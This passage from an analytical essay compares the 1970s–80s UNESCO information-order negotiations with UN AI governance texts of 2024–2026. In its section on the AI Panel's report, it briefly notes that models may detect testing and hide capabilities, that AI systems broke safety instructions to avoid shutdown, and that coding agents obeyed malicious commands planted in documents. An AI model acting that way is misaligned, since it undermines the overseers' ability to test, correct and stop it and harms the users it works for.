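| Duty of states | Answer for what media under their jurisdiction do abroad | Help media in developing countries to obtain resources, and support cooperation among media |
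| Resolution on Zionism and racism | Cited | Not cited |

Article 11 of UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution to the Mass Media* (1978) comes closest to replacing the disputed article. It calls for a guarantee of "favourable conditions for the operation of the mass media", in conformity with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with due respect for each country's laws, but does not specify who must provide it. The Soviet draft, which had made governments answerable for journalists, came closer to a specific duty. Under Article 11, journalists could expect something from governments, but nothing an outsider could measure.

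The preamble cites more than a dozen earlier resolutions and conventions but leaves out the resolution on Zionism. Arab governments got a sentence on the media's role in giving a voice to peoples who struggle against "foreign occupation", a phrase they could apply to Israel and Western governments could apply elsewhere.

Both sides could claim success. Elie Abel, the American member of the MacBride Commission, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 1979 that Western governments, with support from the Non-Aligned group, had "rendered toothless" the original draft. Nordenstreng pointed out that the West had wanted to bury the declaration and had failed. Abel was right about the content, but the text's existence also mattered to the developing countries because Western governments had joined a consensus that information flowed unequally and that states should help correct this.

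### What held the majority together

The Non-Aligned Movement and the Soviet bloc never signed an agreement on the media. Nordenstreng called the supporters of the new order "a capricious gallery of forces rather than a solid coalition", and included left-wing and liberal Western intellectuals among them. Orthodox communists in Eastern Europe feared that Non-Aligned ideas such as interdependence between countries would erode Marxism-Leninism, and most of the new order's supporters there were reformers. Romania often acted independently. China, a rival of the Soviet Union, abstained in the roll-call vote of November 1978. According to McPhail, it could not vote with the socialists while it was trying to buy technology from capitalist countries.

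These governments could vote together because a single text contained something for each of them. Moscow got state responsibility, African governments got a condemnation of apartheid, and Arab governments got the reference to Zionism. The leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement saw a UN agency take up the imbalance in news. Most developing countries gave up little by voting for the whole package, since many of their governments already ran the national news agency and would not have minded being responsible for it.

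The parts had less support on their own. At a UNESCO meeting on racism in March 1978, Iraq, Syria, Jordan and Algeria tried to add a condemnation of Zionism to the draft, and the Soviet Union supported them on behalf of the East European countries. African states led by Nigeria persuaded the four Arab states to withdraw it, according to JTA's *Thwart Arab Move at UNESCO to Pass Measure Equating Zionism with Racism* (1978), and the meeting then agreed on a strong condemnation of apartheid that the United States accepted.

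The African governments wanted Western countries to sign because those were the countries that traded with South Africa. The Soviet Union did not need Western signatures and may have preferred to do without them. In JTA's *UN Parley Assails Israel, S. Africa*, a reporter covering another UN conference on racism that year thought Soviet delegates were trying to provoke a Western walkout so that their country would look like Africa's only friend. This is one reporter's interpretation, but it fits the motive McPhail saw in the media dispute.

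### What the alliance cost, and what it bought

The association with Moscow gave Western editors an easy way to dismiss the developing countries. During the Paris session, the Daily Telegraph wrote of a "motley crew" of Third World and Eastern bloc countries under Soviet leadership. When the session ended, The Times of London reminded readers that the Soviet Union had started the affair. McPhail, who followed the coverage daily, was struck that Western papers uniformly blamed the Soviets for the attack on the free press and praised M'Bow for the compromise, although M'Bow had presented and promoted the contentious draft himself. Readers would have learned much more about Soviet intentions than about why Tanzania wanted its own source of news from Lagos.

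Officials made finer distinctions than editors did. John Reinhardt, who had led the American delegation in Paris, told Congress in 1979 that almost everyone conceded the disparities in communication. He said of the developing countries, "They hear us very clearly, but we do not hear them clearly". George Dalley of the State Department found some of their complaints valid and attributed the unacceptable version of the new order to "its most militant spokesmen".

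In the 1980s *The IPDC*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, attacked UNESCO's programme for communication development. The paper described the information order as part of a formula for "a global socialist state" that served the government-controlled press of the Soviet bloc. The programme was meant to supply equipment and training and had grown out of an American offer of practical help, but its reputation came from a clause about state responsibility that UNESCO had dropped years before.

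Defenders of the alliance reply that nobody in the West listened to developing countries before it existed. The Assembly's resolutions of 1952 and 1962 had brought them little, and Nordenstreng credits the joint front of developing and socialist countries with defeating Western governments and so bringing them to negotiate. The timing of the Western offers supports him. Western diplomats suggested deals in Nairobi while the draft awaited a vote, and the United States offered new help in Paris three weeks before the declaration passed. In 1977 the staff of a US Senate committee warned that a new information order was coming "Whether we like it or not" and that the United States had more to lose from it than any other country.

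The developing countries, however, did not need Soviet votes. McPhail counted 106 of UNESCO's 146 members in 1978 as Third World or Non-Aligned, well over half even without Eastern Europe. Moscow contributed a draft that frightened Western publishers, and it kept returning to that draft for six years. A Non-Aligned text on cables, training and news exchange would have frightened them much less, and Western governments might have approved it politely and funded nothing, as in 1952. The developing countries therefore gained bargaining power from a provision that few of them had asked for, but it also damaged their reputation in the countries whose help they wanted.

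Supporters of the state-control article might have done better by dropping it earlier. Negotiators in 1978 removed the article but kept the passages on resources for media in developing countries. But Western governments had by then been facing the Soviet draft for years, and it is unclear whether they would have accepted those passages without it.

### The vote on the Panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the members of the Panel on artificial intelligence because the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote, and at the start of the same meeting it had appointed an American and a Mexican to the UN's inspection unit that way. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed 40 members for the Panel after three UN bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved his list on 12 February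 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations, she urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), she said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence in the hope of building "controlled surveillance societies". She also objected that members had not been selected transparently.

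The objection is legally weak, because the Assembly may set up bodies to advise it and this one can only assess evidence. Lovelace's remark about authoritarian governments resembles what Western delegates said about the Soviet bloc in the 1970s. Those delegates, however, could cite an article in the draft that would have made governments responsible for the press, and the Panel's terms contain nothing comparable. Two of the Panel's members are American and two are Chinese, and all 40 serve in a personal capacity. The objection makes more sense as a forecast. Later resolutions may cite the Panel's reports as grounds for rules, and a government that expects to oppose those rules has some reason to contest the Panel early. The vote put the American objection on record, which the consensus on resolution 79/325 six months earlier had not done.

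Ukraine abstained because of one Panel member, not because of the UN's mandate. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics. The delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. The UN's account gives no explanation for the abstention of Tunisia, whose officials had done as much as anyone to define the new information order. Another 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote and should not be counted on either side.

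America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and a further group that included Australia, Canada, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and Israel. Israel, whose status had divided the meeting of December 1975, now endorsed a UN body that the United States, its closest ally, opposed. The allies attached some conditions, which met part of the American complaint about transparency. Cyprus called the members' independence essential to the Panel's legitimacy, and Britain wanted the members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish the rules.

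In 2026 the United States asked for a vote that it was certain to lose, while the majority would have preferred not to vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had taken place on such an important matter, as did Mexico. At UNESCO, by contrast, Western countries had used delay, private talks and rival drafts to try to avoid votes they would lose.

### A lone opponent, and a rival with an industry

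The dispute over satellite broadcasting is a better match for the Panel vote than the Western defeat of 1975. In a 1972 test vote, the United States lost by 100 to 1. The majority demanded that the receiving country consent before any broadcast, which the American delegates called censorship at the source. The Soviet Union then took the matter to the UN, where a committee on outer space tried to reconcile the two positions. Dalley told Congress in 1979 that the committee was still trying. Seven years after the vote, the majority did not have the agreement of the United States, a leader in satellite technology.

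Whether US allies sided with Washington at UNESCO seems to have depended on how much a text would affect them. State responsibility for the media would have affected every country with a private press, so Canada, Switzerland and the nine members of the European Community had their own reasons to resist it. When the 1978 session considered resolutions endorsing the new information order in general terms, only seven allies joined the United States in abstaining. Most of the Western group was evidently willing to support a principle that imposed no specific obligations.

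The Panel also places no burden on the allies, and it gives governments without large AI companies a source of expertise that does not depend on American or Chinese firms. Their votes in February are therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a binding safety duty. They could well support one, since a testing requirement would fall mainly on companies based elsewhere, and the European Union already regulates AI developers under its own law. Japan or Britain might decide otherwise if Washington made the matter a test of the alliance. In November, the Western states voted together against a Russian draft.

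Like the Soviet article of 1975, a safety commitment would make governments answer for the conduct of firms under their jurisdiction, because private companies build most advanced AI systems. Western governments rejected this responsibility for the press because they could not answer for newspapers without controlling what they printed. They have accepted it for space, where the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both superpowers joined, makes states internationally responsible for what private companies do. Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon is more like licensing a rocket than editing a newspaper. Rules about what a chatbot may say on politics would be much closer to editing a newspaper, and a majority that put both kinds of rule into one text would give the United States the argument it used successfully in Nairobi.

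China's position differs from the Soviet one in a way that affects what the majority is likely to propose. The Soviet Union owned a large news agency, and Dalley listed the country with the United States, Britain and France among those that controlled the major ones. But the four Western agencies led the trade, so Moscow could sponsor a strict rule on international media knowing that the burden would fall on its opponents. If Beijing now proposed that states be held responsible for their AI developers, it would have to restrain some of the world's strongest companies, although it could do so more easily than Washington because it has more power over them.

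China therefore has less reason than the Soviet Union had to propose a severe text to embarrass the Americans. If it still supports a specific safety duty, other governments could take the offer more seriously than they took Moscow's, because the duty would also burden China. Russia is closer to the old Soviet position because it has few advanced models of its own to restrict and can sponsor resolutions on AI governance with almost no effect on its industry.

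## How texts were worded so that every state could accept them

A majority at UNESCO or in the General Assembly cannot make an objecting country comply, so supporters of a disputed demand have often settled for weaker wording that everyone would accept. In the information dispute, they first handed the question to experts, which postponed the decision. They then chose a weaker verb, listed the other side's principles next to their own, and left out any duty that a government could later break. UNESCO's members had taken all four steps by the end of their 1980 conference in Belgrade, and the governments that negotiated on AI between 2024 and 2026 took similar ones.

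### The MacBride Commission

The bargain in Nairobi that delayed the Mass Media Declaration also led M'Bow to set up the MacBride Commission. Nordenstreng called this "a clever tactical move". UNESCO's members had nearly split over whether the organisation could set standards for the media at all, and the commission of wise men gave them a reason to postpone the argument.

M'Bow chose the commission's sixteen members, each from a different country. The president, Seán MacBride, was a former Irish foreign minister and a founder of Amnesty International who had won both the Nobel Peace Prize and the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. Sergei Losev ran the Soviet news agency Tass. Elie Abel, the American member, had been dean of Columbia University's journalism school. Hubert Beuve-Méry had founded the French newspaper Le Monde, and the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez had long worked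 as a journalist. Masmoudi of Tunisia and Bogdan Osolnik of Yugoslavia were early advocates of the new order. Betty Zimmerman, a Canadian broadcaster, was the only woman. A commission that included both Losev and Abel was unlikely to agree on a drastic remedy, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could easily dismiss its report as the other's work.

The 1978 General Conference asked the members to propose "concrete and practical measures" towards a fairer information order. Nordenstreng thought this request suited the West, because it drew developing countries away from principles about media content and towards practical cooperation. The request also entitled the members to make recommendations, and their report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), contains 82 of them.

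The Commission wanted developing countries to adopt national communication policies and build strong news agencies, with richer countries helping to pay for equipment and training. It mostly agreed with Western governments on press freedom. It asked states to abolish censorship and let reporters seek out unofficial as well as official sources, and it declined to recommend that governments license journalists, because it thought licensing could endanger freedom of information. It moved closer to the West's critics on media ownership. It wanted laws to limit the concentration of media companies, and it preferred non-commercial media where countries were expanding their communication systems.

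Members who disagreed put their reservations in footnotes and comments. Abel objected that the Commission had seen no evidence that commercial considerations necessarily harmed the flow of news. Losev found the report too Western and did not accept the right to communicate as an established right. García Márquez and Juan Somavía, a Chilean diplomat, warned jointly against expecting technology, money and training to solve what they regarded as a political problem. Because members objected for different reasons, governments in every bloc could welcome the report and still point to a member who shared their doubts. Nordenstreng later praised its factual description of the world's communications but found its treatment of concepts mediocre.

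### The Belgrade resolution

The General Conference that met in Belgrade in autumn 1980 did not adopt the 82 recommendations. It thanked the Commission, invited governments to study the report, and negotiated a resolution of its own. After what Nordenstreng calls "patient and painful negotiations", the delegates agreed on the fullest definition of the new order that the UN system ever produced. They listed eleven elements on which the order "could be based, among other considerations":

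1. an end to the existing imbalances and inequalities;
2. an end to the negative effects of certain monopolies, "public or private", and of excessive concentration;
3. the removal of "internal and external obstacles" to a free flow and a better balanced spread of information;
4. a plurality of sources and channels;
5. freedom of the press and of information;
6. freedom for journalists, "inseparable from responsibility";
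7. the capacity of developing countries to improve their own situation, with their own equipment, trained staff and infrastructure;
8. the "sincere will" of developed countries to help them do so;
9. respect for each people's cultural identity, and for each nation's right to inform the world about its interests and values;
10. respect for the right of all peoples to exchange information on equal terms;
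11. respect for the right of the public, of groups and of individuals to have access to sources and to take part in communication.

A government that says an order "could" rest on something has not committed to it. A delegate who liked the second element and feared the sixth could therefore accept both, since the order might rest on neither. The phrase "among other considerations" also left room for unlisted elements.

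Several elements also combine rival positions in one phrase. Western delegates could take "public" monopolies to mean Tass and the state broadcasters, while their critics could take "private" ones to mean the four big news agencies. Censorship counted as an internal obstacle to the free flow of information, and the dominance of foreign companies as an external one. A Soviet official could read a journalist's responsibility as a duty to society that the state would interpret, and an American editor could read it as professional ethics. The delegates avoided choosing between these readings by using nouns such as "elimination", "removal" and "respect" without stating who would eliminate, remove or respect anything. Only the eighth element names a group of countries that owes something to others, and it asks of them a sincere will to help, which no outsider could measure.

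The resolution has a second, shorter clause, which says the new order "should be based" on the fundamental principles of international law in the UN Charter. Nordenstreng considers this the most essential part of the text. For him, the core of the new order was placing the mass media within international law. Every member state in Belgrade, including the United States, accepted the stronger verb "should".

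But every principle in the clause already applied to those states. The Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states and also calls for respect for human rights, so a government that wanted to keep foreign reporters out and one that wanted to protect them could both appeal to it. The delegates used "should" for law they had already accepted and "could" for everything new. This weakens Nordenstreng's reading, since "should" settled none of the questions governments had disagreed on since 1970.

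Each side still had reasons to be satisfied. Nordenstreng concedes that a good deal of diplomatic trading had tilted the list towards the Western view, so that it included press freedom, many sources and free flow but not state control of the media. The developing countries had got every government to accept the name of their programme and to treat the imbalance as something to remove. They also gained a communication aid programme, which the same conference set up. The socialist countries could point to international law and to the responsibility of journalists.

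The 1980 compromise did not last long. Ronald Reagan took office a few months later, and his administration had no interest in defending what Jimmy Carter's diplomats had agreed to. The wording then grew weaker still. In 1980 governments had agreed on what a new order might contain, but by the 1990s the General Assembly recognised only "the call" for what various forums had "termed" a new order, which it described as "an evolving and continuous process".

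Nordenstreng, who supported the new information order, admitted that it had remained relatively shallow. He wrote that a poorly conceptualised idea is easy to suppress once the political forces behind it decline. The delegates in Belgrade could hardly have defined the order more precisely without losing the consensus. When the majority weakened, the order's supporters had no precise text to hold anyone to.

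### Two resolutions on AI in 2024

By convention, the General Assembly "decides" on the UN's own affairs, but it "urges", "calls upon", "encourages" or "invites" governments, in roughly descending order of insistence. Negotiators may spend days choosing among the four verbs for governments, although none makes a request binding.

In resolution 78/265, the American text of March 2024, the Assembly mostly used wording from the softer end of this range. The resolution "encourages" states to develop and support regulatory and governance frameworks for AI, according to *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development*, a report by the sustainable development research institute IISD. It also encourages them to identify, test for and reduce risks before anyone deploys a system. But the encouragement applies where appropriate and in line with national priorities, so a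 government that does no testing can say it has other priorities.

In one stronger passage, as IISD quotes it, the Assembly calls on states and others "to refrain from or cease the use" of any AI system that nobody could run without breaking human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. This comes close to a prohibition, and governments of every bloc accepted it without a vote. But it covers only the use of a system, so it would not apply to a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in its laboratory. The resolution also gives no body the power to decide which systems are impossible to operate lawfully, so each government can conclude that its own are not among them. This let the United States propose the clause without examining its own police forces and China accept it without giving up facial recognition in its cities.

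Resolution 78/311, which China led and the Assembly adopted that July, is about capacity-building. The Assembly asks for more cooperation, knowledge-sharing and technology transfer on terms that both sides accept, and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. China probably had American export controls on chips in mind, but the United States could support the text too because it names no country and defines no unfair practice. The resolution uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" to describe the AI that countries should help each other obtain, but it sets out no measure that would make AI safe.

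Each of the two leading AI powers thus had a resolution on the subject it preferred, and each accepted the other's because doing so required little of it. A group of experts that the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2023 criticised texts of this kind in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The group counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI from governments, companies and international organisations. It found that none was truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage, which led to problems of representation, coordination and implementation.

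### The Compact and the terms of the Panel

In the next text, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, heads of state and government recognised the need "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology". They gave no deadline and did not define a risk that a state would have to reduce. Their firmest commitments on AI were to set up a scientific panel and start a dialogue. As in Nairobi, governments that disagreed about rules could agree to have the matter studied.

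States then needed another eleven months to agree on the terms of the study. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists informal consultations from January 2025, a first draft on 19 March, and five readings of that draft by 12 May. Some changes were small. In a June version (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Panel would issue "scientific assessments". In the version of 17 July (UN General Assembly, 2025), these were "evidence-based scientific assessments", and the text required "balanced geographic representation" among the members.

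The phrase "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" was in both drafts and in the resolution that the Assembly adopted in August, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It describes the Panel's main product, a summary report published once a year. The Panel's members may describe a danger and say how well a given remedy works, but they may not tell governments to adopt it. The UN's climate panel works under a similar formula.

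The MacBride Commission had more freedom than the UN's AI Panel. UNESCO's members asked the Commission's sixteen experts for measures, received 82, and then passed a resolution that included none of them. The General Assembly avoided having to discard recommendations by instructing the Panel's forty experts not to make any. This probably made the Panel easier for skeptical governments to accept. It also means that a safety duty can enter the UN process only if a state proposes it.

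A second limit excludes military AI from the work of both the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel has applied it strictly, treating even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military. It can therefore study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme that used the same model.

The Dialogue's terms are softer still. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments and others are to "discuss" international cooperation, "share" best practices and lessons, and "facilitate" open discussions on governance. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides, and it does not include preventing harm. Safety appears in a list of seven themes: safe, secure and trustworthy systems; capacity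 gaps; social and economic implications; compatibility between different countries' approaches; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The United Nations has grouped these themes into four clusters for the meetings.

Some of these themes are in tension, as some of the Belgrade elements were. A government that wants strict safeguards and one that wants powerful open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, can each find a theme among the seven that supports its position, and the resolution does not rank the themes. The compatibility theme assumes that countries will keep regulating AI differently, which is realistic but excludes few policies.

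### What the Panel reported

The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, a few days before the Geneva meeting. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who, like MacBride, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Many of the report's findings are about how little governments can verify.

Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The members concluded that without independent testing of the kind medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Leading companies have started restricting models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the companies set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

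The tests are also becoming less reliable. Models may have memorised published answers, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which then cannot be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may recognise when someone is testing them. If such a model can also deceive, it could hide a dangerous capability, either on a person's instruction or by its own choice. In the laboratory, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

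The members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions. They also cited an experiment in which attackers hid commands in the documents and code that widely used coding agents read. The agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The Panel counted more than 40 types of existing governance instrument and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

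Other passages would help a government that wanted to wait. The Panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop biological agents, but it said the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act now on too little evidence, or wait for more and find that it is too late. A delegation can quote this dilemma to support either acting or waiting.

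Where the Panel came closest to giving advice, it wrote much as the delegates in Belgrade had. Its members said that AI agents require action and that "there is a need" to improve cooperation with operators of critical infrastructure, but not which government or company should do what. They wrote that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. They dealt with their own differences in a general statement that the report has broad consensus and that nobody had to endorse every point. In the MacBride report, by contrast, readers could see that Losev objected to one passage and Abel to another.

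The findings on testing are still the most useful thing the UN has produced for a future safety commitment, because they point to a fairly plain remedy. If developers control the evidence, a specific duty would require them to give independent evaluators access to their models before release. The Panel's mandate does not allow it to propose this. The Panel plans special briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It did not name loss of control over AI systems, although the list is open.

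### The Geneva Dialogue

The Dialogue on 6–7 July was a large and unusually broad meeting, though counts of attendance vary. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, welcomed "nearly 4,000" people. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states.

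Ministers and ambassadors spoke in plenary, and participants split into thematic discussions, one for each of the four clusters. A general exchange and a closing ceremony followed. Nobody negotiated a text. According to a United Nations transcript, Tammsaar told the opening session that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them".

Secretary-General António Guterres went further, calling for common safety baselines for the most advanced systems and setting out what he called red lines. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records the red lines in full. He said AI must never strip away human dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He also called for a ban on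 weapons that select and kill people without human control, while acknowledging that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. His red lines did not include AI that helps people make biological weapons, or systems that escape their developers' control.

His most specific proposal was a child safety pledge. Its first rule is that companies should have child-specific testing and independent oversight in place before releasing any AI system that children can use. This specifies who must do what and when, so it goes a good way towards passing the first test for a safety commitment, although it doesn't specify who the independent overseers would be. But the pledge is for companies, which could decline to sign it, and it places no obligations on governments.

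Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to go further. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they asked for the meeting's summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Even the Secretary-General's red line on human rights divided the delegations. The three scholars at EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in the statements of Türkiye and Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the February debate on the Panel, so the omission from the group's statement shows how a common text loses content before it reaches the full membership.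 The scholars also found that the statements contained very little on which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The only theme they thought could produce commitments was universal access to the technology and the capacity to govern it.

The co-chairs, Tammsaar and Egriselda López of El Salvador, released their summary on 8 September. It runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from a policy institute at New York University. The UN's digital office condensed their conclusions in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs "observed" four areas of "emerging convergence":

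- AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system.
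- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place for countries to meet.

The co-chairs listed four areas where they thought delegations were coming to agree. These mention risks only in half a sentence, as something to weigh against opportunities. None names the prevention of severe harm, whether from loss of control, cyberattacks or biological misuse, although the Panel had presented its findings on control to the same meeting. The rest of the 18-page summary could include worries that only some governments shared, and the safety session had dealt with testing and incident reports. But the next co-chairs will have less to start from on any concern left out of the areas of convergence.

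The verb in the third area is also weak, because a ministry could consider children's safety, approve a harmful product anyway, and still comply with the sentence.

### The texts and the three tests

On the three tests for whether a safety commitment holds, the AI texts compare as follows.

| Text | Specific duty on states | Conduct of the leading AI states | Survival of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
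| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | Partial: stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, as each state judges | Neither the United States nor China had to change anything to comply | Neither has faced an unwelcome demand under it |
| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | None on safety | Nothing on safety to act on | No safety duty to object to |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | General promises on risk, specific ones to create the Panel and the Dialogue | Governments created both bodies | Both bodies outlasted American opposition |
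| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | None, though the Panel must report every year | Nothing on safety to act on | The Panel outlasted the American vote against its members |
| Co-chairs' summary (2026) | None | Nothing to act on | States did not vote on it |

The promises to create institutions did best. A reader can easily check whether the UN has a forty-member panel and whether it publishes a report each year. These promises also survived an objection from the United States, the strongest AI power, because the Assembly can carry them out without American cooperation. Only a developer and its government can carry out a duty to let outsiders test a model, so the Panel's survival is weak evidence that such a duty would survive.

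The clause in Resolution 78/265 on refraining from certain uses is the closest these texts come to a safety commitment by states. To make it specific, the Assembly would have had to name the systems it covers or appoint someone to do so, and a text with either addition probably would not have passed without a vote.

### The defence of consensus

Diplomats who prefer these weak texts have reasons. Two weeks after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) called it a "timely and substantive step" at a time when governments rarely agree on anything. The Center on International Cooperation argues that only the UN can bring every country together on formally equal terms, along with companies, academics and civil society. It admits that this inclusiveness, which gives the UN its legitimacy, also makes it hard to move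 beyond the lowest common denominator.

The better argument is that later negotiators can build on weak texts. The Compact's promise of a panel led to resolution 79/325, forty appointments, and a report that any delegate can now cite on the failings of safety tests. The civil society groups that asked for red lines in Geneva based their request on resolution 78/265. The Center on International Cooperation suggests in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations and the structure of the meeting in New York. It expects them to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, which would be a stronger result than the convergence their predecessors observed.

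The information dispute gives reason for caution, because a series of texts can also get weaker. UNESCO's members went from a commission to a list of eleven elements, and the General Assembly later acknowledged a "call". The first texts on AI are only two years old, so it is too early to say whether they will get stronger or weaker. Their supporters have one advantage over the supporters of the new information order, since the Panel will keep producing evidence whatever the diplomats write, while the MacBride Commission stopped work once it had delivered its report.

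The evidence that consensus keeps major powers involved is weaker. American delegates joined the consensus in Belgrade in 1980, but the United States left UNESCO four years later. It also let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025 but voted against the Panel's members six months later. Nordenstreng attributes the first reversal to a change of strategy in Washington, and no wording agreed with one administration could have prevented the next from changing course. Soft wording may have made leaving easier, since the United States had gained little from the text that it would lose by leaving. But the United States might never have supported a stronger text, and the search for agreement did at least bring American offers of help.

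Consensus also blocks harmful duties, as it did when it kept the Soviet article on state responsibility out of the Mass Media Declaration. It would let governments that value free expression refuse a text that combined rules on dangerous AI with controls on political speech. But it also lets a government that dislikes testing requirements have them removed.

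## How demands for rules were exchanged for development aid

A government that wants a duty removed from a text usually has to offer something in return, and rich countries have often offered development aid. The governments that asked for the duty may accept because they need the aid with or without it. In the 1970s, information ministers in poor countries might have liked a right to complain about foreign news agencies, but they also needed trained reporters and working transmitters, which a declaration could not provide.

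The timing of this exchange favours the donors. The countries that wanted a rule give it up on the day a conference adopts the weaker text, while the aid comes over the following years, if the donors pay. At UNESCO, the donors paid much less than the programme needed.

### Reinhardt's offer

John Reinhardt, who led the American delegation to UNESCO's 1978 General Conference, contrasted "restrictive declarations" with "positive cooperation". He offered American help, public and private, for regional centres that would train journalists and broadcasters in developing countries. He also promised a major effort to use communications satellites to serve rural areas. Nordenstreng found little new in this programme, but Reinhardt had launched it before UNESCO's whole membership as a political demonstration. It became known as a "Marshall Plan of Telecommunications", after the American aid that helped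 rebuild Western Europe after 1945. Some delegates from developing countries doubted that the offer was sincere.

The Conference still adopted the Mass Media Declaration three weeks after the offer, but Nordenstreng conceded that the offer had given Western governments some leverage over the wording.

Reinhardt also suggested a conference on communication aid, and M'Bow took up the idea. According to McPhail, at a planning meeting in Washington in November 1979, the American chairman, Roland Homet, proposed a consultative group on communications development, while Masmoudi of Tunisia proposed projects that many countries would run jointly. Most delegates sided with Masmoudi and wanted UNESCO at the centre. When governments met in Paris the following April, the Americans still asked for a body outside UNESCO, but gave way during the week. McPhail considered the request a misjudgement, because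 opposition to the American plan united the developing countries.

Those countries also got their view of aid into the founding text, which the UN's *Questions relating to information* (1980) reproduces. It said that donors should not attach political conditions to assistance, and that equipment and training would not close the gap unless political and economic obstacles were also removed. The text called the new programme "an essential stage" towards a new information order, so on paper nobody had accepted aid in place of the order. African foreign ministers took a slightly different line in June 1981, when the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the International Programme for the Development of Communications* (1981) called the programme "the logical conclusion" of the earlier debates at the UN and UNESCO. They may have meant that the debates had led to the programme, or that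 the debates could now end.

### The programme and its money

UNESCO's members set up the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC) in Belgrade in 1980, at the same session that agreed on the eleven elements of the new order. The General Conference elected a council of 35 states, taking regional balance into account, to choose projects and divide the money. The council was supposed to seek consensus first. UNESCO provided $1.75 million from its regular budget to start the programme in 1981–83, so the United States paid part of that through its dues. The rest of the funding depended on voluntary contributions, which governments and others could pay into a Special Account.

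Masmoudi had reported more ambitious ideas in 1980, including an international levy on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and a deduction from the profits of multinational companies. Either would have given the programme an income that did not depend on donors' goodwill, but governments adopted neither.

The council first met in Paris in June 1981 and chose Gunnar Garbo of Norway as its chairman. According to the UN's *Questions relating to information* (1981), India, Iraq, Mexico and the Netherlands announced the sums they would give, and France, Nigeria, Norway, Venezuela and Yugoslavia promised contributions but had not yet decided the amounts. Only three of these nine were rich Western countries. The United States, which had proposed the talks that led to the programme, was not among the nine.

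By 31 July 1982, governments had pledged $3.36 million to the Special Account and paid $1.18 million of it, M'Bow reported in the UN's *Questions relating to information* (1982). The council's budget for 1982 was $910,000, of which $741,000 was for projects.

The council chose its first projects in Acapulco in January 1982. Governments and regional bodies had proposed 54, and the council funded 14 directly, many with far less than they had requested. The largest were a news agency for some fifty African countries and a news network for Asia and the Pacific. Others included a broadcasting training scheme in the Caribbean and a study of how countries could exchange news by satellite.

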